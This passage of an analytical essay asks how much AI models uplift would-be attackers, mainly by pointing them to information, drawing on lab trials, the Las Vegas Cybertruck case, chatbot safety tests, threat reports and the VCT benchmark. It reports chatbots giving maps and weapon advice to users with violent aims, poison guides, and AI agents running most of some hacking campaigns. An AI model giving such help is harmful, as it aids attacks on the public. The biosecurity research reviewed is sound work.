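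Another possibility is that the long task was too easy to show a difference. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, describe a pilot exercise in which three of the five people with only the internet finished within two attempts. They warn that when most of a control group can complete a task, a trial will miss uplift even if it is there. A control score of 0.582 limits the possible gain, since a perfect score would be only 1.7 times as high. That limit explains why there was no fourfold gain, but the group with models scored far below perfect, so it can't explain why there was no gain at all.

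The subtask results suggest that the paper did not simply make the models redundant. Although the groups' average scores were nearly equal, the group with models did significantly better on the fourth subtask, and the internet-only group did better on the second, third and fifth. They scored the same on the first. The models may have explained some points well and misled people on others, or the differences may be mostly noise. Scores in the group with models also fell slightly over the course of this task, although they rose on most of the other tasks.

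Refusals may have held that group back. When the researchers ran four models on the task without participants, two refused most or all of the prompts. Participants could switch to another model, and across all tasks 89.6 percent of model users gave no indication of difficulty with safeguards. This led the researchers to suggest that plausible wrong answers would deter misuse better than refusals. But participants may have met refusals without mentioning them, and the researchers list refusals among the limits on this task's results. If refusals cancelled out a real benefit from the models, giving both groups the paper does not explain the tie.

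A mistake in the instructions matters less. The version for human participants left out a required section, which accounted for three of the ten marking criteria in the final part, so the researchers scored people on the remaining seven. This makes it hard to compare people with models working alone, but it is not an obvious reason for the two groups of people to tie, since both had the same incomplete instructions.

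The sample was also small, with 15 participants listed for the task. Even if there were 15 in each group, and assuming for illustration that individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the groups would run from about −0.20 to +0.10. The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the models.

Having the key paper did not remove all need to search for information. One participant with a model used it to look up figures, format files and draft steps, then checked the numbers against the original sources. This person complained that the model's suggestions were generic until the question became more specific. A task that starts with the key paper can still involve many smaller searches, and models may be better or worse at those than at finding the paper.

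The tie between the groups is therefore weak evidence that help with finding information accounts for much of the uplift. It is somewhat better evidence that these models, with their safeguards on, gave novices little net help in working from a paper they already had.

A trial with four groups could settle the question for a given task. Two groups would get the paper and two would not, and one group in each pair would also have a model. If the model raised scores by 30 points without the paper and by nothing with it, the gain would come from the model either helping people find the paper or supplying its contents. Adding a fifth group that got only pointers would distinguish between these two explanations.

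*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon trial that separated the stages of help differently. In the trial, 527 novices wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. One group planned with a search engine on the first day and revised the plans with a model on the second, while another group had the model from the start. In at least one of the four fields, the model had statistically significant effects on both new and existing plans, in opposite directions. Helping someone start a plan is evidently different from helping them improve one, so a trial that measures only one kind of help can mislead. However, the design does not isolate help with finding information, because a model used to revise a plan can still name new sources.

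### What participants said the models did for them

Scale AI and SecureBio also asked participants to write notes after each task, and had a language model sort the notes by the kinds of help they described. By this count, 93.5 percent of those with models used them for research, 80.5 percent asked for direct answers and 76.6 percent sought explanations. (These figures fit a total of 77 records and can't be shares of 57 people, so some participants presumably appear more than once.)

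The definition of "research" covers asking a model to locate, confirm or provide facts, protocols or references. It includes asking for a number from a paper as well as asking which paper to read. The 93.5 percent is therefore a poor measure of how often the models pointed people to sources.

The participants also named the most useful form of help they had received. Conceptual explanations drew 35 percent of responses, information retrieval 25 percent, and error detection 12 percent. In their notes, members of the internet-only group reported trouble both finding information and understanding it. One person had to go through several links to find anything relevant, even with specific keywords. Another, working on the pathogen questions, found material that was "far too complex for me to understand". Better guidance on where to look might have led this reader to something simpler, though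 an explanation would have helped more directly.

The researchers got a different ranking when they compared the two groups' notes. After statistical adjustment, access to models raised the share of notes that listed resources by 16.1 percentage points and the share that described correcting a major error by 37.2 points. It did not significantly change the rates of "independent explanation" or "independent research". The researchers concluded that error correction, followed by resource consultation, may account for more of the gain than explanation or information gathering. This favours the view that answers and troubleshooting matter more than help with finding information.

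The disagreement arises partly because the two methods measure different things. A novice would naturally remember an explanation that took half an hour to read and left them feeling much better informed, even if it didn't change their final answer. They would be less likely to remember a ten-second correction, though removing one wrong choice can turn a failure into a success when a question earns credit only for the exact set of answers.

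People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) found that experienced programmers thought AI had cut their working time by 20 percent when it had slowed them down. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports an experiment on simple tasks in which people expected a task to take 43 seconds with AI, but it took 86. Their forecasts for working without AI were close to correct. Ranking kinds of help by usefulness is harder for a participant than estimating how long a task takes.

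The comparison of notes has its own problems, which are serious enough that it shouldn't simply override the participants' ranking. "Independent" explanation and research exclude, by definition, anything that came from a model, so we can't infer from the lack of a rise in these rates how much explaining or information gathering the models did. Explanations of how a biological process works did become more common, by 20.6 points. Major error corrections rose by an average of 37.2 points (confidence interval 5.6 to 66.5), which is hard to reconcile with the fact that only 16.9 percent of the model users' records contain even one. The automated sorting also recorded refusals by a model in 22 percent of the records of the internet-only group, who were not supposed to be using one.

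*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims. The trial's overall gain in accuracy easily meets this threshold, but the rises in error corrections (p = 0.010 after adjustment for multiple comparisons) and resource lists (p = 0.039) do not. The number of sources per note rose by 0.38, which is clearly significant but may not be a sign of navigational help. One of the sample resource lists in the sorting instructions includes ChatGPT, so some of the added sources may just be the chatbots that participants had been using.

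## An eight-week laboratory trial with novices

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a trial that could measure P(carry out), the factor that planning and screen-based trials do not measure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory, each working alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was harmless.

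No participant had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques, and four in five were undergraduates. Active Site randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each group had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work. All participants first took a four-hour lesson in using models. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests, so refusals are a less likely explanation for the results than they were in RAND's trial. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

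Active Site told the participants very little, which makes the trial useful for studying how people find information. For each task they got a goal and a fully equipped laboratory, but no protocol, definitions or equipment training, so they had to research an approach. They chose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The goals may have given them a start, though. One success criterion in the paper names the type of cell and includes a technical term for a round of growth, so a participant who saw that wording would have had two good search terms from the outset.

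### How many novices finished

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent).

| Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
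| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture comes closest (p = 0.059), but Hong and colleagues used one-sided tests, which check only for a benefit from models. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value.

The trial was also much less sensitive than its designers had intended. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them, and the experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12 and 27 percent. So few people finished that one or two lucky participants could have changed which group did better, and the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

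After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in a statistical model to get a steadier estimate. They estimated a 1.42-fold effect on a typical task, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95 percent probability that the true value lies in that range. The probability of any benefit was 85.5 percent. In the computer-based novice trial, success rates rose roughly 3.5-fold, well outside this interval, but the tasks were very different.

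The result surprised most of the experts. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that several people had somewhat lowered their estimates of current risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk also converged after the forecasters saw the result and one another's estimates. The forecasters expected that if a future repeat found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

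### Signs of help with finding

For many laboratory tasks, people must research an approach and identify the materials before they can start. If models help people find information, more of those with access to a model should get past this stage, and they should do so sooner.

Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the group with models completed each step, except the last step of assembling DNA. (Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17 steps rather than 21 of 22.) These results are far from independent. Anyone who completes the fifth step of a sequence has already completed the first four, so an early lead carries through to the later steps even if the models give no further help. A second analysis, which used only the furthest step each person reached, put the probability that models helped at between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task.

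People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier and in fewer attempts. The six days are the difference in the average time participants spent without a success, including those who never succeeded, so the gap comes partly from more people succeeding and partly from people succeeding faster. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in time on the other tasks.

The records of participants' online activity are harder to interpret. Participants with access to models sent an average of 23 prompts a day and made fewer web searches than the internet-only group. As in OpenAI's trial, this could be because the models directed them to useful sources or because the models answered their questions directly.

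In the DNA task, people with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the others, but the two groups asked for the correct materials at similar rates. A model that tells someone which material to order is giving a substantive answer, not pointing to a source. Still, the date of the first request roughly indicates how long a person took to settle on an approach. The models seem to have shortened that time without making the approach any more likely to be right. A bad recommendation can waste days in a laboratory, compared with the 15 minutes the woman spent reading in the footbridge example.

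In the exit surveys, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Participants with models could split their votes among three companies' products, which may have lowered each model's ranking, but they also kept watching videos throughout the trial. The internet-only group found useful videos without a model, so P(find) was probably already high for demonstrations of basic technique, and better pointers could have added little.

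Between weeks two and eight, participants with access to models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those without access increasingly believed they were missing out. Among participants with access, heavier use did not predict success at cell culture.

### Whether directions can replace skill

The low completion rates in both groups fit an older argument about tacit knowledge. The philosopher Michael Polanyi held that science depends on know-how passed on through practice and tradition as well as on explicit methods. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a study of past biological weapons programmes, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a lack of such know-how, and of organisations able to maintain it, held these programmes back more than any shortage of information or equipment.

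Her argument implies that directing users to a text does not give them the skill to use it. Someone who writes up a method already has the skill and writes for readers who have it too, so the text leaves out whatever the writer does without noticing. A newcomer can't search for the missing part, because the text doesn't name it and the newcomer doesn't know what to call it. A failed experiment doesn't show which movement was wrong. In a large programme, much of the know-how also belongs to a team whose members have learned to work together, and a complete set of documents doesn't recreate that team.

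About 94 percent of Active Site's novices failed to complete the core tasks despite eight weeks of access to the web, as we would expect if this argument is right. The cell culture results are harder to reconcile with it. The designers had expected cell culture to be difficult because people traditionally learn from a mentor how to keep cells sterile and judge their health by eye. Yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it without a mentor. Videos may be part of the reason, since watching someone's hands conveys things that a written protocol leaves out. Recommending the right video is navigational help, and in that case the help can pass on some of the skill.

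Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), writing for SecureBio in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that "tacit knowledge" covers several things that differ greatly in difficulty. They distinguish bodily skill and a group's shared practices from "weak" tacit knowledge, which is expert judgment that has been or could be written down but is hard to find in practice. Help with finding information could make a real difference to this last kind. For example, a tip about a common failure may exist only in an old forum thread, and a newcomer who doesn't know what the failure is called will probably never see it.

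They also estimate how long each skill takes to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without it, while running a whole protocol or recognising common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a protocol to local conditions or diagnose an undocumented failure can take years. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, and they point to the 7,500 students who enter an international competition in engineered biology each year.

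The students are weaker evidence than they seem, because they usually have supervisors and teammates, who provide what Ouagrham-Gormley says a lone reader lacks. The time estimates are more useful. By these figures, 156 hours is enough to learn manual techniques but barely enough to learn to run a long protocol. We would then expect many novices to succeed at cell culture and few at the longer tasks, which is what happened. A six-month trial might have found a much higher completion rate in both groups.

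Brent and McKelvey go further in a 2025 paper for RAND, which *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) summarises. They propose breaking tacit knowledge into separate capabilities, and suggest that a model may be able to give guidance in words for many of them. Their main example is a Norwegian terrorist with no scientific training who learned to build a bomb from online sources, fixing unexpected problems as he went. He shows that a determined person can sometimes acquire the skill alone, though one success doesn't show how many others tried and failed. He also found his sources before chatbots existed, which suggests that someone that persistent may not need a model to find them.

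### Unskilled hands or wrong advice

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, challenged the tacit-knowledge explanation more directly in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the group with models. They focused on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right components from a supplied set and a suitable method of joining them before doing any work by hand. Participants could make both choices at a computer, so a good model should have been able to help.

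In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had asked for the correct ones, but only 12 of them succeeded, so lack of manual skill seemed to have stopped nearly four in five. However, many of the 56 had also requested incorrect components and then used those. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore counted what each person used in the last attempt.

| Stage of the DNA task, group with models | People | Share of the previous stage |
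|---|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right components | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

Only 29 people could have succeeded, however skilled they were at the hands-on part, so the success rate in that part may have been as high as 41 percent. The transcripts showed that the models often gave incorrect advice.

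The 41 percent figure is probably too high for the group as a whole, because people who worked out the right components may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that some of the others might have failed there anyway. Wrong choices and mistakes at the bench held the group back by similar amounts. If all 60 people had used the right components and method, and 41 percent of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. If the 29 who did use them had made no mistakes at the bench, all 29 would have finished.

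This weakens the view that hands-on skill matters most, but it does not support the view that finding information is the main barrier. Participants had a list of the components, and the difficulty was working out which ones fitted together, so they needed a correct substantive answer. Even so, a pointer to a good tutorial might have served them better than the answers they got, because it would not have steered them towards the wrong components. The internet-only group, which had to rely on such resources, did about as well on this task.

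Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found, and handle badly written prompts much better than the 2025 models did. They expect that future trials could find greater uplift, and the counts above give a rough idea of how much. If correct advice had brought the number of successes on the DNA task to 25, the success rate would have been 32 percent, compared with 18 percent for the internet-only group, a 1.8-fold uplift from better advice about components and method alone. Newer models might also help people diagnose failed attempts, which would raise the 41 percent as well. But even if a model gives the right answer to a researcher rereading a transcript, a novice won't necessarily follow it.

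Repeating the trial with current models would be the best test, but it would be slow. According to METR, the first trial cost $1.9 million and needed four people's full attention for more than a year, and four leading models came out while it was running. METR proposes such trials about twice a year, to check what the faster benchmark tests seem to show.

### Whether novices are the right people to test

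Some critics of the trial think it tested the wrong people. Someone who knows the field can ask precise questions, notice a wrong answer and follow up on a good one. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices' inability to do this may help explain why models score well on expert-written tests but helped little in the laboratory. If so, experts will benefit from a new model long before novices do, and policymakers who wait for a trial with novices to show uplift will act too late. Past attackers have often had scientific training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in the sciences, and the anthrax letters of 2001 probably came from a senior researcher in American biodefence.

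The argument for testing novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million would attempt mass murder, and that a country has 300 million people without a doctorate in biology and 200,000 with one. It would then have 300 dangerous novices and, on average, 0.2 dangerous experts. The experts would be the greater threat only if each were more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice. That is impossible on Active Site's core tasks, because about 6 percent of the novices succeeded, and an expert who always succeeded would do only about 17 times better. But the trial did not test obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project. Each missing stage would reduce a novice's chances, so an expert's advantage over a whole project could be far larger. The assumption that experts and novices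 are equally likely to want to do harm is also a guess.

Trials with experts are harder to run. METR recommends piloting them now, but warns that experts are difficult to recruit and that success is harder to define when the task is new research. Experts also differ so much that two small groups may not be comparable. One proposed solution is a crossover trial, which compares each expert with themselves. Each does one task with only the internet and a matching task with a model, and half start with the model. But this design would understate the value of navigational help in particular, because experts who start with the model will remember the terms and sources it supplied and can use them in the internet-only task.

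A better test would use people who have practical skill but don't know where to look, such as laboratory technicians or biologists from a neighbouring field, but Active Site excluded them by design. Specialists working in their own field would be less suitable because they already know the literature.

*From Protocol to Pipette* describes a largely unexplored case in which a novice designs an experiment with a model and then has trained staff or robots at a commercial laboratory carry it out. The novice's lack of practical skill would no longer matter, and help with finding and understanding information would matter much more. But the laboratory's staff would have to accept the plan, and they might recognise what they were making.

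## What attackers and hacking groups have asked models for

Researchers set the task in a trial, but in real cases people choose what to ask a model, so their questions give some idea of which gaps they wanted it to fill. The evidence comes from police investigations, journalists, and AI developers' published reports on users they have banned.

### Four kinds of question in the Las Vegas case

On 1 January 2025, a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, Matthew Livelsberger, a master sergeant in the US Army's special forces, fatally shot himself. Six days later, police announced that he had used ChatGPT in his planning. They released slides of his questions, which the AI Incident Database summarises. According to TechSpot, he asked them over about an hour in the days before the explosion. The questions fall into four kinds.

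| Kind of question | Subject, in general terms | Help a direct reply would give |
|---|---|---|
| Where | Places to buy guns, explosive material and fireworks along his route | Navigational, in a loose sense |
| Which | A class of explosive product | Navigational if the reply only names products, substantive if it describes them |
| Whether legal | Laws on explosives and fireworks | Substantive, unless the reply only names the law |
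| How | Technical questions about explosives | Substantive |

A shop's website or a state agency could have answered the questions about buying and the law. Naming a shop, like naming a supplier in the MIT exercise, is navigational help only in a loose sense, because it leads the user to goods instead of information. The technical questions called for substantive answers. Livelsberger evidently wanted both kinds of help, but a list of questions can't show which replies he relied on.

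The Las Vegas sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called Livelsberger's use of generative AI a "game-changer". He said it was the first case he knew of on US soil in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a particular device (MPR News, 2025). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had "responded with information already publicly available on the Internet" and had also warned Livelsberger against harmful or illegal activities (Carrier Management, 2025).

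Both statements can be true. McMahill was describing what Livelsberger did and OpenAI where the information came from, so neither addressed what he would have managed without ChatGPT. A special forces soldier probably needed less help than most people with the practical side. A model therefore had the most room to help him with finding information, but shops and state laws are easy to find. ChatGPT may have saved him no more than an evening of searching, although a good answer to one of the technical questions could have mattered more. In the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025), experts disagreed about whether ChatGPT's role should cause concern, though many thought policy had not kept up with the technology.

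### The argument that the information was already public

OpenAI's reply relies on an argument common in such cases, that the model added no risk if the information was already public. The strongest form of this argument uses marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what existing technology already creates. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging models by this added risk instead of by all the harm someone could do with them. The paper is about open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, but the same comparison works for a chatbot. Experiments with an internet-only control use the same reasoning, but they compare test scores instead of harm.

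*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of a framework for assessing the risk of releasing a model openly. An analyst first specifies the threat, then works out how much risk exists without open models and what defences exist without them. The analyst next gathers evidence of the extra risk that releasing the model creates, assesses how hard it would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

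In the Las Vegas case, these steps favour OpenAI. The threat was one man buying goods and driving them to a hotel. Without ChatGPT, he could have found the information almost as quickly by using a search engine or telephoning a shop, so a refusal would have delayed him only slightly. The defences that matter operate when people buy things, and any legal check on a purchase works the same way however the buyer heard of the shop. A general rule against such questions would also turn away everyone who wants to know whether fireworks are legal in Arizona. This argument is stronger than simply claiming that the information existed somewhere.

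Public information can still be harmful under the framework, though. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the research of the time was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open models in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also found that studies of misuse had often covered different steps of the framework under different assumptions. Knowing that information is already public covers only part of the second step, because it shows that people could obtain the information without a model but not how long that would take.

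That time can vary a lot. Suppose the woman with the humming footbridge wants to buy aluminium clips, and half of the 200 pages her search returns name a shop that sells them. By the formula for a random search, she will read about two pages on average, which takes half an hour at 15 minutes a page. A friend who names a shop saves her 15 minutes. If she instead wants the cause of the hum, and only one of 200 documents explains it, five hours of reading gives her a 10 percent chance of finding it. A shortlist of five that includes the right document raises that chance tenfold, to 100 percent, and takes at most an hour and a quarter to read. Directions therefore help her much more with the explanation than with the shop, although both are equally public.

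This reply is weaker for patient readers, because someone willing to spend 50 hours would get through all 200 documents without help. So the claim that anyone determined enough could have found public information is close to true for people who really are that determined. Pointing adds the most risk among people who would otherwise have given up, and nobody knows what share of would-be attackers they are. We can't tell from Livelsberger's hour of questions what he would have done if it had failed. The claim about determined people also assumes that they already know what to look for. If the model brings up a method the user had not considered, it creates an attention hazard even if the method is in every library.

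Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, describes a *New York Times* article reporting that members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, asked a chatbot about modifying motorcycles for jumping, practised a great deal, and then used the motorcycles in an attack. Pearl thinks a reputable book on off-road riding would probably have been just as useful. He is probably right about the content, but someone would first have had to choose the book, and a chatbot that recommended it would have been giving navigational help. The practice presumably mattered more than either the information or help finding it.

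### Maps for violent users, and questions about poisons

The Las Vegas questions came from one man. Two reports from 2026 cover many more conversations, and each describes a different kind of help.

The first is *Killer Apps*, which the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate produced with CNN. Researchers posed as 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland and signalled an interest in violence to ten popular chatbots. The scenarios included school shootings, assassinations and attacks on places of worship. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* dates the tests to November and December 2025. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that the study was published on 11 March 2026 and collected 720 responses across 18 scenarios, an average of four per chatbot in each scenario.

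Eight of the ten chatbots regularly helped. Perplexity and Meta AI helped in almost every exchange, while Snapchat's My AI and Claude refused most of the time. Only Claude reliably discouraged the supposed attackers.

The study's main result combines two kinds of help. Some replies gave locations or maps, including maps of school campuses, which is navigational help in the same loose sense as giving the name of a shop. Others gave advice on weapons, which is substantive help. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* describes a conversation with DeepSeek about choosing a rifle. A chatbot that gave maps but refused all advice on weapons would pose a different risk from one that did the reverse, even if both helped equally often.

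The study measured how willing the chatbots were to help. It could not measure uplift because it had no comparison group looking for the same things with a search engine. Many schools publish campus maps, so refusing to provide one would delay a real attacker by a minute or so. A refusal would probably help, if at all, by interrupting someone who was still undecided, and Claude's discouragement might help in the same way. Gizmodo called the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour, which seems fair if they are taken as an estimate of danger. They are still strong enough to show that most of these chatbots gave ordinary directions even after a user had stated an interest in violence.

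In July 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of ChatGPT users around the world had asked how to make poisons and biological weapons. Pearl dates the questions to the summer of 2025, while The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* dates them from that summer onwards. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the conversations and, according to people familiar with the matter, judged some of the replies "deadly accurate".

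By these accounts, the alarming replies went beyond naming textbooks. Some users received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. But a guide's accuracy is weak evidence that anyone could have succeeded with it, as the gap between written tests and Active Site's laboratory trial suggests. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It told the newspaper that it refers cases to law enforcement when it judges the danger credible, so it apparently did not consider these users serious threats.

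The Decoder calls it an open question whether chatbots create new risks or "simply make it easier to find information that's already out there". The word "simply" is misleading, because making information easier to find is itself a new risk if difficulty was what stopped people. It adds almost no risk if they would have found the information anyway. We can't determine which applies from the conversations OpenAI flagged, since nobody knows how many of the users had already tried a search engine.

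### From research help to running the attack

The record on hacking groups is longer because developers have published reports on them since 2024. In February of that year, Microsoft and OpenAI described five groups linked to the governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly used OpenAI's models to look up public information, translate, find errors in code and write simple programs. One group had asked for the names of experts and organisations working on defence in the Asia-Pacific region, which is close to pure navigational help. OpenAI judged that its models offered such groups little that existing tools did not.

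Google reached a similar conclusion about its Gemini models in January 2025. Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, later wrote that hostile groups had been using Gemini "mostly for productivity gains". TechTarget reported that state-backed groups from more than 20 countries had used it, with Iranian groups using it most. Google thought generative AI let skilled hackers work faster and gave less skilled ones a way to learn.

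The reports don't quite show that the models' main contribution in this period was help with finding information, because "research" covers both finding information and explaining it, as it did in Scale AI and SecureBio's trial. A hacker who asks about a published software flaw may get the title of the notice that describes it or a full explanation of how it works, and a company could record either as research. Translating and correcting code are not help with finding information.

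In November 2025, Google (2025) reported that attackers had begun to use malware that relies on AI and alters its own behaviour while running. The same month, Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), this way of working has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. In most of the hacking operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and looked through the stolen data. In one case, an affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters copied login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Anthropic notes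 that such operators often don't understand the systems they break into, because they leave the details to the model.

In November 2026, Google said that Russian-speaking hackers had run the first fully automated AI cyberattack. Otto (2026) reports that the attackers' tools gave up stealth for speed and left noisy traces, but succeeded without human help.

The three factors in the formula for success (finding, understanding and carrying out) all describe the user when the model is a chatbot. When a person hands the whole job to an AI agent, the factors describe mainly the agent, and the user needs little more than a goal and access to the model. A rule against naming sources in replies would do almost nothing to stop an operation like this, because the user never asks for a source.

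### What companies see and choose to publish

The trend is real, but the published cases probably exaggerate it. Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. An attack that an agent runs by itself is more notable than a hacker asking which manual to read. In February, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a series named after its threat intelligence group, was still describing productivity gains. In May, Google wrote that hostile users, like ordinary users, most often want help with research and troubleshooting. This does not contradict Anthropic, which was describing new kinds of misuse rather than common ones.

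Navigational requests are also hard to detect. In one of Anthropic's cases, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers and intermediaries for goods with both civilian and military uses. His automated system collected prices and links for about 40 items per tender. Anthropic acknowledges that such activity is hard to identify because each request looks mundane by itself. Safeguards designed to catch dangerous instructions would therefore tend to miss requests about where to find things, and threat reports would undercount them.

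One company's logs also cover only part of what a user does. Anthropic found a platform for life-science researchers that used another developer's model for questions Claude would refuse, so the Claude logs alone would have shown only the harmless part of the work. A user may also have spent days on a search engine before opening a chatbot, which the chatbot's logs would not show.

Companies also decide who hears about a case. According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate, OpenAI banned an account for use linked to potential violence but did not alert the police, and months later the account's owner allegedly killed eight people in Canada. Commercial motives can also influence what companies disclose. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) announces the new threat of autonomous attacks and promotes a Google product for defending against them. The promotion doesn't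 make the report false, but a company selling such a product has little reason to publicise attackers who only asked a model for help finding information.

Logs can't provide a control group either. In its September report, Anthropic tries to measure uplift in terms of harm, by speed, scale and depth. Its investigators can observe what happened with Claude, but they have to guess what would have happened without it. The guess is fairly safe for an agent that copies data from 40 organisations in a day and a half, since few people could work that fast by hand. It is much less safe for navigational help. A hacker who asks where to find a manual and opens it a minute later may have saved a week of searching or only a few seconds.

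### Whether pointing mattered only for a time

Early records of hacking are consistent with models mainly advising people, which included helping them find information. The records are too vague to show that this help was ever the largest part of the advice. In the most serious recent cases, the work that models carry out clearly matters more. Finding information still matters, though, because much of it now happens as part of that automated work.

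A Chinese-speaking group in Anthropic's September report kept thirteen AI agents running on a schedule to collect public documents, including American military and government pages. Other software summarised and scored the results for the group's readers. A person using a chatbot would have had to request this searching and ranking one question at a time. Another user in the same report, who described himself as a defence intelligence writer, used Claude in 2026 to help him study foreign weapons programmes, and his work included ranking public sources by credibility. Judging which sources deserve attention is a clear example of navigational help.

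Google's May report includes a case in which hackers gave a model the source material rather than asking it where to look. They experimented with supplying a collection of more than 85,000 past software flaws so that the model would analyse code more like an experienced specialist. The model contributed its ability to apply the material, and pointing the hackers to the same collection would have been much less useful.

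The same Google report also describes someone who wanted to know the exact make of a prominent target's computer and asked the model to find photographs of the target with it. Even if the photographs were all public, finding them one by one would have taken patience, and Google says that this kind of reconnaissance would once have required significant manual effort. Because the useful facts about a particular person are few and scattered, help with finding them may remain valuable long after agents can carry out the intrusion.

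The change in hacking also depends on software being able to do nearly all the work of breaking into a computer. Software cannot yet do most of the work in a biology laboratory. Anthropic's September report includes five biological cases, all involving working scientists whom the company does not accuse of intending harm. One researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on a dangerous virus with two of Anthropic's weaker models, using the models' knowledge of the scientific literature. Anthropic judged that the models gave limited help, mainly with clerical work. In another case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design.

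Both scientists needed a model mainly to design studies, analyse data and write, rather than to tell them which papers to read. Any experiments would still depend on people and equipment in a laboratory. Specialists like them already know where to look. Directions could matter most to novices with harmful plans in biology, but developers have published almost nothing about them, apart from OpenAI's banned users, who are known mainly through the *Wall Street Journal*'s sources. The published logs contain very little evidence of what these novices would have found without a model.

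## Benchmarks built from questions a search cannot answer

Trials with people take months, and chat logs have no control group, so developers test most new models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a model works through alone. The best-known benchmark for biological misuse is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety released in 2025. Its questions are "Google-proof", meaning that a web search will not readily answer them. The VCT is therefore a good test of expert troubleshooting, but it barely measures how well a model helps users find information.

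### How the questions resist searching

The original VCT has 322 questions about practical laboratory work with viruses. Each describes an experiment, often with an image, and the person or model has to work out what went wrong or what to do next. The questions cover methods with dual-use potential, but SecureBio left out general molecular biology and anything overtly hazardous. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks models' scores, the questions were meant to test knowledge that matters for competent laboratory work and is hard to find through web searches, and experts then reviewed them.

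A question like this about the humming footbridge might show a photograph of the railing after a repair that removed the low tone but not the high one. The reader has to pick the true explanations from a list of six. No web page discusses that railing, so a searcher can only collect general principles and reason from them.

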